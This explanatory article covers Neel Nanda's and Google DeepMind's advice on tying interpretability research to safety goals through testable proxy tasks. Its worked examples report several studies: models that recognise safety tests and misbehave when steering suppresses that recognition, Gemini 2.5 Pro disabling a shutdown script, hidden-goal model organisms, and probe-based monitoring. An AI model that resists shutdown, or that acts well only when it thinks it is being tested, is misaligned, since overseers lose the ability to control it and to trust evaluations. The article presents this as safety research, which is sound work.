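# Neel Nanda's advice on keeping a safety goal in view during interpretability research

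## Where the advice came from

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than twenty papers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Nanda advises researchers in the field to name a goal that would bring the world closer to safe advanced AI, their "North Star", and to tie each piece of work to it through a task they can test on today's models.

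The advice addresses a particular kind of failure, in which a researcher picks a respectable question, runs careful experiments, and publishes the results without bringing safe AI any closer. This is hard to notice during the research because the experiments work and the numbers improve. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Nanda and seven colleagues set out the advice in full, warns that such research is easy to do. The warning drew on their own experience of doing it for much of 2024.

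### What the researchers look at

A neural network is a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that run to billions. Training sets them through many small adjustments, each of which makes the network slightly better at a task such as predicting the next word. The weights then stay fixed while the network processes a prompt, computing more numbers, called activations, layer by layer on the way to an answer. Anyone with the model's files can read all these numbers, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Nanda compared interpretability research to biology. Evolution also produces intricate things through small, blind changes, with no pressure to make them easy to understand, and biologists still learn a great deal about them.

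The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from prompts that have some property and from prompts that lack it, then fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. A steering vector uses activations to change behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at noticing safety tests. The company's researchers subtracted the activations for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those for a prompt like "you're in a test". The difference is a direction that roughly represents being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the model acted more as though nobody were testing it.

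Both tools require the researcher to know beforehand which concept to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction that the SAE learns, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The number of directions, m, can be very large (the DeepMind team trained SAEs with about 131,000), but only a few of the f's are nonzero for any one word. Researchers call these components latents and hope that each stands for a concept a person can understand, such as a question mark or a threat of violence. They usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, which is how far the sum falls from the true x, and its sparsity, which is how few latents are active at once. Improving one tends to worsen the other, because an SAE allowed to use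 more latents can copy x more closely.

### Two meanings of "north star"

Nanda has used the phrase "north star" in two senses. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, the first of a sequence of posts from April 2025, he divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. Each stage after the first has its own north star. The aim of exploring is simply to gain information, the aim of testing is to find evidence for and against a key hypothesis, and the aim of writing up is to compress the findings into something short and true. The sequence also applies the phrase to the overall aim of a project, which usually takes months to reach. None of these aims has to concern safety, and Nanda hoped that researchers in other experimental sciences would adopt them too.

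In the December 2025 post, the North Star, now capitalized, is a stepping-stone towards AGI (artificial general intelligence) going well. AGI means AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. "AGI goes well" is the ultimate goal, but it is far too large to guide a project. A North Star is a smaller goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them, which would help people judge whether later, more capable models are safe. The post's wording is slightly inconsistent, because Google DeepMind at one point calls the North Star "the real goal". That phrase distinguishes it from the stand-in task that researchers can measure today, and AGI going well remains the ultimate goal.

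### From full understanding to partial use

Nanda did not start out with this view. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, nearly went into finance, and then joined Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, whose group had found individual neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things such as curves. While there, in March 2022, he published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which collects 19 arguments for how the research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some are specific, such as auditing a finished model for deception before its release. One is only a general intuition that understanding these systems should help. In a later comment on the list, Nanda wrote that he went back and forth on whether such theories should guide daily work. He thought it better to keep several in mind than to reason backwards from a single fragile one.

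His standard for success at that time was very high. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he likened the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, and said he wanted to know the actual algorithms a network runs. One of his own results made this look possible. He had studied a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as

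cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Adding angles is rotation, and rotating past a full circle starts the circle again, so the wrap-around required no separate step. Nanda found the whole method in the network's weights.

Nanda already cared more about checking whether a given system was safe than about a general science of deep learning. But he also told AXRP that being "too goal-directed" can be a mistake in basic science. In another 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said he was most productive when poking around without a set direction. He also warned there that it is very easy to trick yourself, and in his later advice he built a procedure around that worry.

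By July 2025 Nanda had lowered his ambitions for interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a "low chance" that it would be "an incredibly big deal" to a "high chance" that it would be "a medium big deal". Real models had turned out to be too messy to understand well enough to rule out hidden deception. He no longer expected interpretability to provide that guarantee, and he didn't expect anything else to provide it either, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. He did not want the field to shrink, because partial understanding had begun to produce useful results and he thought it could produce many more if researchers pursued them deliberately.

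### The sparse autoencoder lesson

The team's work on SAEs did the most to shape the advice. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind had said its interpretability team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The larger hope was that SAEs would turn any activation into readable concepts and make everything else in interpretability easier. There was some progress, in that SAEs still worked on frontier models and new designs lowered the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity.

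Nobody could say how useful a lower error was. An error of zero would be wonderful but looked out of reach, and the metric could not show whether an error smaller than last month's made the tool good enough to catch a deceptive model or brought it no nearer. Nanda said in the December 2025 talk that he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team then stopped asking how faithful the decomposition was and started asking what anyone could do with it.

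Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result in 2025. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs should have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts that contain a jailbreak (text that tricks a model into complying). They predicted that a classifier built from a few readable latents would pick up the concepts that matter and ignore accidental quirks of the training data, so it should work better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, which draws on everything in the activations.

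The model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and the classifiers used its activations at layer 20. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar set, which came from different sources. The training data included four jailbreaks, and the unfamiliar set included two new ones. The unfamiliar set also had new kinds of harmless prompt that look harmful. For example, it had requests to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals, while the training data had requests to count the words in one.

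The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in both training and validation, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Classifiers that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Extra training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Classifiers with enough latents (about 20 according to the report's summary, 5 or more according to its detailed results) did nearly perfectly on familiar data, but their scores dropped more than the linear probe's on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of the prediction.

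One reason may have been that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost information the probe needed. In a further check, the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

The experiment could show SAEs doing worse than the linear probe but hardly better, because the probe was already close to perfect. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win, since "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts. They had also used SAEs to clean the data. One latent separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. If they had not fixed this, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut.

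Other results pointed the same way, though, and the team gave these more weight than its own experiment. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, compared SAE classifiers with simple baselines across many datasets and found that the SAE classifiers rarely did better. Simpler tools also matched SAEs at exposing bad data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reported that newer SAEs scored better on the 2024 metric, reconstruction, but that these gains did not carry over to practical tasks. The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs and kept them as one tool among several.

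SAEs did prove useful, mostly for finding things nobody was looking for. They helped researchers discover that models plan ahead and have internal signals for whether they have information about a person or place. Nanda's favourite case is an Anthropic contest in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and several teams raced to find it, some with SAEs and some without. A team with SAEs won, and its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well, so the investigator probably deserves some of the credit. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, but that probes and steering vectors work better when the researcher already knows the concept.

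Work from late 2026 shows a similar split with a different tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons, with no extra training, to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay which argues that the field misread the evidence that made SAEs seem necessary. Cammarata thinks most neurons are readable as they are, whereas researchers had believed that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. If Cammarata is right, the 2024 effort tried to undo a tangle that mostly wasn't there, and a falling reconstruction error would never have revealed the mistake.

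### The change of strategy

On 1 December 2025 the team announced that over the past year it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its aim and turned to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well. One reason was disappointment with the ambitious programme. Another was that models now showed hints of scheming and awareness of being tested, so researchers could study in a real system what had been mostly speculation a few years earlier. Without calling for ambitious work to stop, the team argued that one more researcher would probably do more good on tasks tied to safety. Others in the field dispute this judgement.

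In the talk, Nanda said that an objective task helps to show that a finding is true, while linking the task to a North Star is meant to make the finding useful, since plenty of true findings matter to nobody. The team's experience with SAEs is good evidence for using objective tasks, because it learned in 2024 and 2025 that practical tests beat internal metrics. It is weaker evidence for the link to a North Star, because the team chose the harmful-intent task for being measurable, of interest to others and favourable to SAEs, and did not derive it from a safety goal. The claim that tests should be derived from a goal about AGI rests more on argument than on this episode.

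Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted its main focus from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and that real incidents of misbehaviour now need investigating. These reasons have little to do with disappointing metrics. The DeepMind post had already used the Sonnet 4.5 steering work by Lindsey's team as its opening example of what interpretability should look like, so the two laboratories did not reach their positions independently.

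## Turning a safety goal into a task that can be tested today

Google DeepMind calls a project "focused" when it begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work would help AGI go well. The researcher finds a problem that stands in the way, and solving it becomes the North Star. North Stars usually concern future models, which nobody can experiment on yet, so the researcher next chooses a proxy task that can be measured on a current model and whose results bear on the larger goal. The researcher then tries to solve the task, starting with the simplest methods, and keeps checking that it is still relevant to the North Star. The theory of change normally stays the same, but the North Star may need refining and the proxy task may need replacing.

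### Where the goals come from

In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets out the theories of change it finds most convincing. The team thinks its tools are good at finding qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but bad at being complete or precise, so it looks for ways to help that don't need a complete explanation.

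One safety goal is to find out why a model did something harmful. Suppose a model slips a security hole into important monitoring code. If it was scheming, its developer has to raise the alarm and fix the cause, but if it was confused, a much smaller response will do. This goal leads to a research area the team calls model biology, the study of what drives a model's behaviour. Explaining a single incident requires much less than proving that a model is safe, because the investigator only has to weigh the evidence for and against a particular explanation, while a proof would have to cover everything the model might ever do.

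Under another theory, people assume that a model may be misaligned and try to get useful work from it without letting it do serious damage, which leads to monitoring. A linear probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model already computes, so a company could run one all the time and send only suspicious cases to slower, more expensive checks. Researchers can normally test a safeguard by having a capable model try to get round it and measuring how well the model does. Google DeepMind admits that they have no equally dependable test when the safeguard includes an interpretability tool, because the tool's success depends on details of the model's internals.

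Interpretability can also help when other kinds of safety work stop working. Testers try to make their scenarios realistic, but the team expects that models will eventually recognize them as tests. A steering vector that suppresses this recognition might keep the existing tests usable, and it has different weaknesses from a better-written scenario.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5, link by link

In the main worked example, the theory of change is that people need to judge how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work, did not plan it this way. According to Google DeepMind, it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment.

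Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model works as an agent and could do something wrong, such as deleting files that would incriminate it. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers were also suspicious because they had found, using an SAE, that latents for fake or fictional content were more active on these scenarios in the final model than at an earlier stage of training.

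They then chose 14 directions that might represent the recognition of tests. Ten were SAE latents. The other four were steering vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each direction v, they changed the activations x at every token (roughly, every word) to

x′ = x − αv

where α sets the strength of the push. They tuned α by hand, aiming for a visible effect without garbled output, and threw out any garbled responses.

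Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most directions led to rates between 1% and 5% or to no misbehaviour. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE directions at the same strength. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so subtracting an arbitrary direction at that strength isn't enough to cause misbehaviour.

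The 8% that Google DeepMind quotes is the highest of 14 results. The team warns that researchers on such a project should optimise how well they suppress the model's recognition of tests, and not the misalignment rate, because that rate is what they want to measure. Quoting the highest result comes close to breaking that rule.

Google DeepMind also draws a stronger conclusion than Anthropic did, that the original tests measured test recognition rather than alignment. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the previous model, Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the steering. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's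 rate stayed at zero even with steering. Anthropic's researchers also found no evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone, and they suspected that noticing a test reminded it of its principles.

The hardest part of this proxy task is knowing what the subtraction removed. Suppose v is a sum, e + g, where e represents being tested and g represents behaving well. The steered activations are then x − αe − αg, so the model loses some of its inclination to behave well along with its recognition of the test, and it may misbehave even if it would never do so in real use. The random directions don't rule this out, because there is no reason to expect them to contain g. Anthropic responds that the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct and that the SAE latents do not seem to represent ethics. Its researchers thought this made it less likely that the misbehavior came from removing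 g, but they could not rule it out.

Hua and colleagues avoided the problem by building a model whose test behaviour has no moral content. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), they trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of data that code handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act as though deployed and stop writing type hints, which misaligned concepts in the vector would hardly explain. This is good evidence that such vectors can act on a model's recognition of tests, though it doesn't show that the Sonnet 4.5 vectors were free of misaligned concepts. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026), a model steered towards the idea of automated grading gave less agreeable and more Machiavellian answers. Either that direction also carries personality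 traits or the belief in being graded changes them, and steering alone doesn't show which.

The same steering has had less effect on later Claude models. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua noted that steering Claude Opus 4.5 made it talk less about tests but had little effect on its misalignment. Hua guessed that training explained the difference. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling those in the tests but stopped doing so for Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5's good behaviour may depend less on recognising a test. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that steering Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased misbehaviour, mostly compliance with harmful requests. In April it found much the same for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

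Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' approach to an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing test awareness left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Test awareness apparently reduces self-preservation in this model, but it was rarely present to begin with, so suppressing it had little effect.

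The North Star goal is still some way from being met. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Choosing the proxy task

Google DeepMind suggests judging a proxy task by whether success at it would make you believe you had made progress towards the North Star. Success has to be a good deal more likely if you have made progress than if you haven't. The reconstruction error of SAEs failed this test because nobody knew what a lower error implied.

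The contest that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 to find a model's hidden goal does better. Its North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The model's builders knew its goal and the investigators did not, so the investigators' answers could be checked. Winning also requires finding out what is going on inside a model, so the contest avoids the common complaint that measurable tasks are too narrow for interpretability.

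The DeepMind team still had a reservation. The investigators received a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had given the model its goal, and some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. Such a search could succeed without helping researchers understand models better, and the investigators of a future system may have no such documents to find. By the team's own criterion, a win should change a researcher's mind much less if it depended on the documents. One fix would be to withhold the dataset. Google DeepMind allows for restrictions of this kind, such as researchers agreeing not to read a model's outputs, as practice for a system too capable for people to judge.

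When a project aims at understanding, the proxy task can be to test a prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, which an experiment can check. The prediction doesn't have to be about safety, as long as it tests a hypothesis that is relevant to safety.

Casademunt and colleagues published concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and those examples sometimes share a feature that the model shouldn't learn from but that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training. The researchers' North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. For the proxy task, they used data with a misleading cue in every example and tried to stop the model from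 learning the cue without altering the data. This is a demanding test because the data contains no exceptions from which the model could learn that the cue is irrelevant.

Several ideas failed before the researchers found one that worked. They identified directions in the activations that stand for the unwanted concept and removed them during training. For a single direction u of length 1, the removal is

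x′ = x − (x · u)u

which leaves x with no component along u, so the model has to learn the task some other way. The main result was that this could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Google DeepMind cautions that enough training pressure will break any such intervention. Better training data is also a strong competitor, and a company would have to change its training systems considerably to use the method.

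When no good proxy exists yet, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting. Its example is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what the important future models of this kind will look like. In the companion post, Google DeepMind is a little more hopeful and thinks studying any current model of this kind would probably be instructive.

### Simple methods first

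Once a researcher has a task, the Google DeepMind team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the quickest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and inventing something new only when these fail. The team thinks interpretability researchers, including its own, are too fond of elaborate techniques.

The main case is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro resisting shutdown. The model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. At some point it learned that its next request would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The study's North Star was being able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is.

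Methods that use a model's internals were expensive to run on a model of that size, so the team began by reading its reasoning. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. It sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini then complied every time. The team stopped there, without examining any activations.

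The result explains Gemini's behaviour in that setting better than it explains resistance to shutdown in general. Palisade, a research group also studying the problem, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team could not examine those models and could only speculate that coding models treat the script as a puzzle. Reading a model's reasoning also works only while the model writes it in words, and Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably shift eventually to models that reason in vectors.

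*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also supports trying prompts early. It studied a model that produces a marker when it classifies a situation as a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering vectors were less effective. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, so the wording mattered.

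The Sonnet 4.5 work supports method minimalism less clearly than the team suggests. Google DeepMind says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. In longer tests, where another AI questioned the model over several turns, Anthropic singled out two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, but the other was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. Method minimalism still allows tools like SAEs, since the team welcomes a complicated method that beats the simple ones on a task that matters.

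### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such admissions and miss every lie the model planned more carefully. The remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star, to test on different data, and to change the proxy when it no longer tracks that goal.

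The advice doesn't include a way to notice when a proxy has drifted from the safety goal. It doesn't specify how often to run these attacks, who should run them, or what result should make a researcher abandon a proxy. The people running a project are badly placed to judge, because their numbers can keep improving after the proxy has drifted.

Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 suggests measuring the same thing in a second way as a practical check. The easiest sign that steering has suppressed a model's awareness of tests is that the model stops mentioning them. In a blackmail scenario, the steered Opus 4.6 almost entirely stopped. Anthropic's researchers then took 50 random tokens from each response and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to look for awareness that the model had not expressed. Steering had reduced this unexpressed awareness too, but it remained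 fairly common. Counting only the explicit mentions would have made the problem look nearly solved. The second measure is also a proxy, and a sensitive one, since a single hit among the 50 tokens was enough for a response to count.

A few months earlier, Hua had urged Anthropic to reduce spoken awareness to zero, expecting unspoken awareness to fall too. A commenter replied that the mentions might disappear because steering had suppressed something else, such as a willingness to say controversial things. The Opus 4.6 result gives both views some support, because the two measures fell together but by different amounts.

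Even a perfect count of test awareness might be the wrong target. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two kinds of remark about being tested in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The researchers also inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, and 10 of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction. Steering that lowers the total could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind of remark it removes.

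### Model organisms or natural behaviour

A proxy can also mislead because of the model it uses. Researchers sometimes build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a particular trait. This lets them know the right answer in advance and study the trait before it appears in ordinary models, but the model organism may have quirks that no ordinary model shares. Google DeepMind prefers organisms that display one specific property to general stand-ins for a misaligned future model. It also expects a more convincing North Star and proxy task from anyone who works with model organisms. The companion post still encourages people to build and share good ones, and to look for their flaws.

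Natural behaviour has the opposite drawback. Nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so the confound is hard to exclude. Hua and colleagues knew exactly how their model should behave in deployment, but only because they had trained it to behave differently there. Sonnet 4.5 was a real product, though, so a method that worked on it has a fair chance of working on its successors. The result from Hua and colleagues makes the steering method more credible, and the Sonnet 4.5 result shows that the problem occurs without anyone deliberately creating it.

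For lie detection, Google DeepMind would prefer examples of models lying of their own accord, such as when someone asks whether they faked a test. Researchers first have to establish that the model is lying and not just mistaken, and the team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until there are better examples.

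## Using the goal from day to day and while exploring

A proxy task shows whether a project has worked, but a researcher makes many smaller choices before then, such as which experiment to run next or whether to chase an odd result. Much of Nanda's April 2025 advice is about these choices. He recommends writing down goals on three timescales: an overall goal for the project, which usually takes months; a sub-goal for the current part of the project, which takes weeks; and an objective, which is a concrete result to reach within days. If an experiment fails, the researcher can then drop the objective and continue the project. The goals only help if someone keeps checking the work against them, and Nanda thinks people would be shocked at how effective it is just to ask whether the work serves the goal.

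### A goal without a hypothesis

The aim also changes over the four stages of a project, which Nanda calls ideation (choosing a problem), exploration, understanding (testing hypotheses) and distillation (writing up). During exploration, the aim is just to gain information.

A researcher may start exploring with only a broad question, such as what changes in a language model when it learns to chat. The understanding stage begins once they have a specific hypothesis to test, such as that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should have a hypothesis and an obvious next step while they are still exploring. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), his guide for newcomers, he writes that he often spends more than half of a project working out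 what is going on and what the plan should be.

Gaining information is still a goal, because a researcher can fail at it. Nanda measures it by how much the researcher learns per hour, which usually favours a quick, rough experiment over a slow, conclusive one. In his guide, the rule of thumb for a small practice project is that two hours without learning anything is a reason to try another approach. On a larger project he allows five hours, and after two days of learning nothing he would seriously consider doing something else.

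The standard of evidence rises from stage to stage. While exploring, it is fine to study a single prompt in depth and to believe something false for a while, as long as new information keeps coming in. When testing a hypothesis, the researcher should pick examples at random, because it is easy to choose flattering ones without noticing. Nanda also finds it useful to ask which of two hypotheses made a result more likely. In the language of probability,

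odds of A over B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If both hypotheses predicted the result equally well, the ratio is 1 and the experiment does not help the researcher choose between them, however well the result fits their favourite. Nanda thinks putting numbers on this is generally overkill. He also warns that the formula can mislead during exploration, because it compares only the hypotheses someone has thought of, and at that stage the true explanation is usually not among them.

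### Reviews and failing fast

Nanda suggests stepping back at least once a day to check that the current task is still the most important one, and doing a longer review at least once a week. The weekly review covers the current goal, progress towards it, what took the most time, and what remains confusing. He argues that better ideas are often easy to find, but that nothing in normal work prompts people to look for them.

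Between reviews, Nanda wants researchers to stop deciding what to do and carry out their plan. Planning and carrying out a plan are different states of mind, and someone who tries to do both at once keeps interrupting an experiment to wonder whether it was the right one. The plan can be rough. He would normally spend no more than a few hours on it, including estimating how long each step will take, and he expects to depart from it a good deal.

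He also advises researchers to ask how they could find out as fast as possible that a direction will fail. This usually means finding an assumption the whole project depends on and testing it crudely, perhaps on a small model or a small amount of data, before working on the project for weeks. But researchers can also change direction so often that nothing gets a proper trial. The reviews help with this too, because they give researchers a set time to reconsider.

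### Limits on exploratory projects

All this assumes that someone will eventually notice when an exploration is unproductive. Google DeepMind doubts that people will notice on their own, because an unimportant problem can be as absorbing as an important one. Its December 2025 post therefore sets limits on exploratory projects, in which researchers choose what to do next out of curiosity rather than by using a proxy task.

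The researcher should begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view, not only under a single theory of change. Reasoning models are an example. Many standard interpretability tools are for studying one pass through the network, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens with some randomness in each. Almost any progress could therefore help explain why such a model did something alarming. Other examples are deception in deployed models and the question of whether models have goals or beliefs. Google DeepMind excludes toy models, very small language models and purpose-built model organisms as too artificial, though it admits the concept is fuzzy and subjective. It also favours settings that few people have studied, because the easy discoveries are still there.

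The next limit is a time-box, a period fixed in advance during which the researcher can follow curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks. At least once every few days, the researcher should still stop to ask what the big idea is and whether the work has been sidetracked. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, a target Nanda calls "aggressive". The right length depends on how slow the experiments are and how many people are involved. When the time is up, the researcher should look for a proxy task, ideally after talking to someone outside the project.

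A researcher who has no task by then but wants to continue may extend once, for another fixed period. At the team's own pace, that allows about a month of exploration without a test. Elsewhere in the same post, the rule is softer, and the two weeks can be just a check-in, after which a researcher who sees signs of progress may continue if they consciously decide to. The strict version protects better against self-deception, since someone absorbed in an unproductive line of research can usually point to signs of progress.

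The test should not rely purely on interpretability concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks they have found a model's representation of being tested. They could report that an SAE latent has causal effects and that the text activating it seems to be about tests. Google DeepMind would be more impressed if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts led the model to commit more blackmail. Anyone can count acts of blackmail, whereas the evidence about the latent depends on the researcher interpreting the SAE correctly.

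Google DeepMind allows the researcher to choose the task after seeing the findings. This makes exploration possible, but it also lets people pick a task they already know will make their idea look good. As a partial remedy, Nanda advises researchers in his guide to record which results came before a claim and which came after, and to give more credit to predictions made in advance. A researcher who chooses the task late can still write down the expected result before running it.

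### From "Wait" to a hybrid model

The Google DeepMind team's main example of an exploratory project is one that Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin carried out through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The team calls its account of the project stylised, so the project itself was probably less tidy.

Venhoff and Arcuschin were studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers make these models by further training a base model, which has learned only to predict text. An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), had examined 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. The reasoning models expressed doubt, tried out examples and returned to earlier steps, while other models worked more linearly. Venhoff and Arcuschin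 wanted to know what the extra training had changed.

They started with a simple comparison. At each token of text written by a reasoning model, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the KL divergence

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the two models give to token w, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree exactly. It turned out that the models differed strongly in only a few places, mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model goes back on something it has written.

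Perhaps the base model could not backtrack, or it could but did not start when it should. The researchers let it continue from "Wait", and it backtracked fairly well. They then hypothesized that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning and that training mostly teaches them when to use each one.

To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to intervene. They trained SAEs on 430,122 sentences of reasoning. These SAEs had between 5 and 50 latents, far fewer than usual, so they sorted the sentences into broad types of step. For each type, the researchers found a steering vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step, and they added a general vector for the overall style of reasoning text. As the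 hybrid writes, the reasoning model processes the text so far, the SAE identifies which type of step should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations without changing its weights.

The score was the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The best result in the October 2025 paper came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The base model got 63.4% right, the reasoning model 86.4% and the hybrid 84.4%, so the hybrid recovered 91% of the gap (21.0 of 23.0 points) with steering on 12% of tokens. Recovery was 57–58% for two other Qwen pairs and only 3.5% for a smaller Llama model. On easier school problems, the large base models already scored above 90%, which left little gap to close.

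The researchers then removed parts of the hybrid for the QwQ-32B pair. With the general vector alone, it scored 76.8%. Adding the trained vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and adding random vectors at the right moments gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right time therefore added about 7 points, which supports the hypothesis. But the general vector, which involves no timing, accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. The reasoning model also affected more than timing, because the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which that model assigned the highest probability. This could have passed on some of the model's information about what to write.

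The 91% was also the highest of ten results, from five pairs of models on two sets of problems. On the school problems, the same pair recovered 57.9% of a much smaller gap. Recovery was lower for the two smallest base models, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the steering directions in small models may be less clean. The proxy task made it possible to test the idea that training mainly teaches timing, but one high score doesn't settle it. The results support the idea better for the larger models than for the smaller ones.

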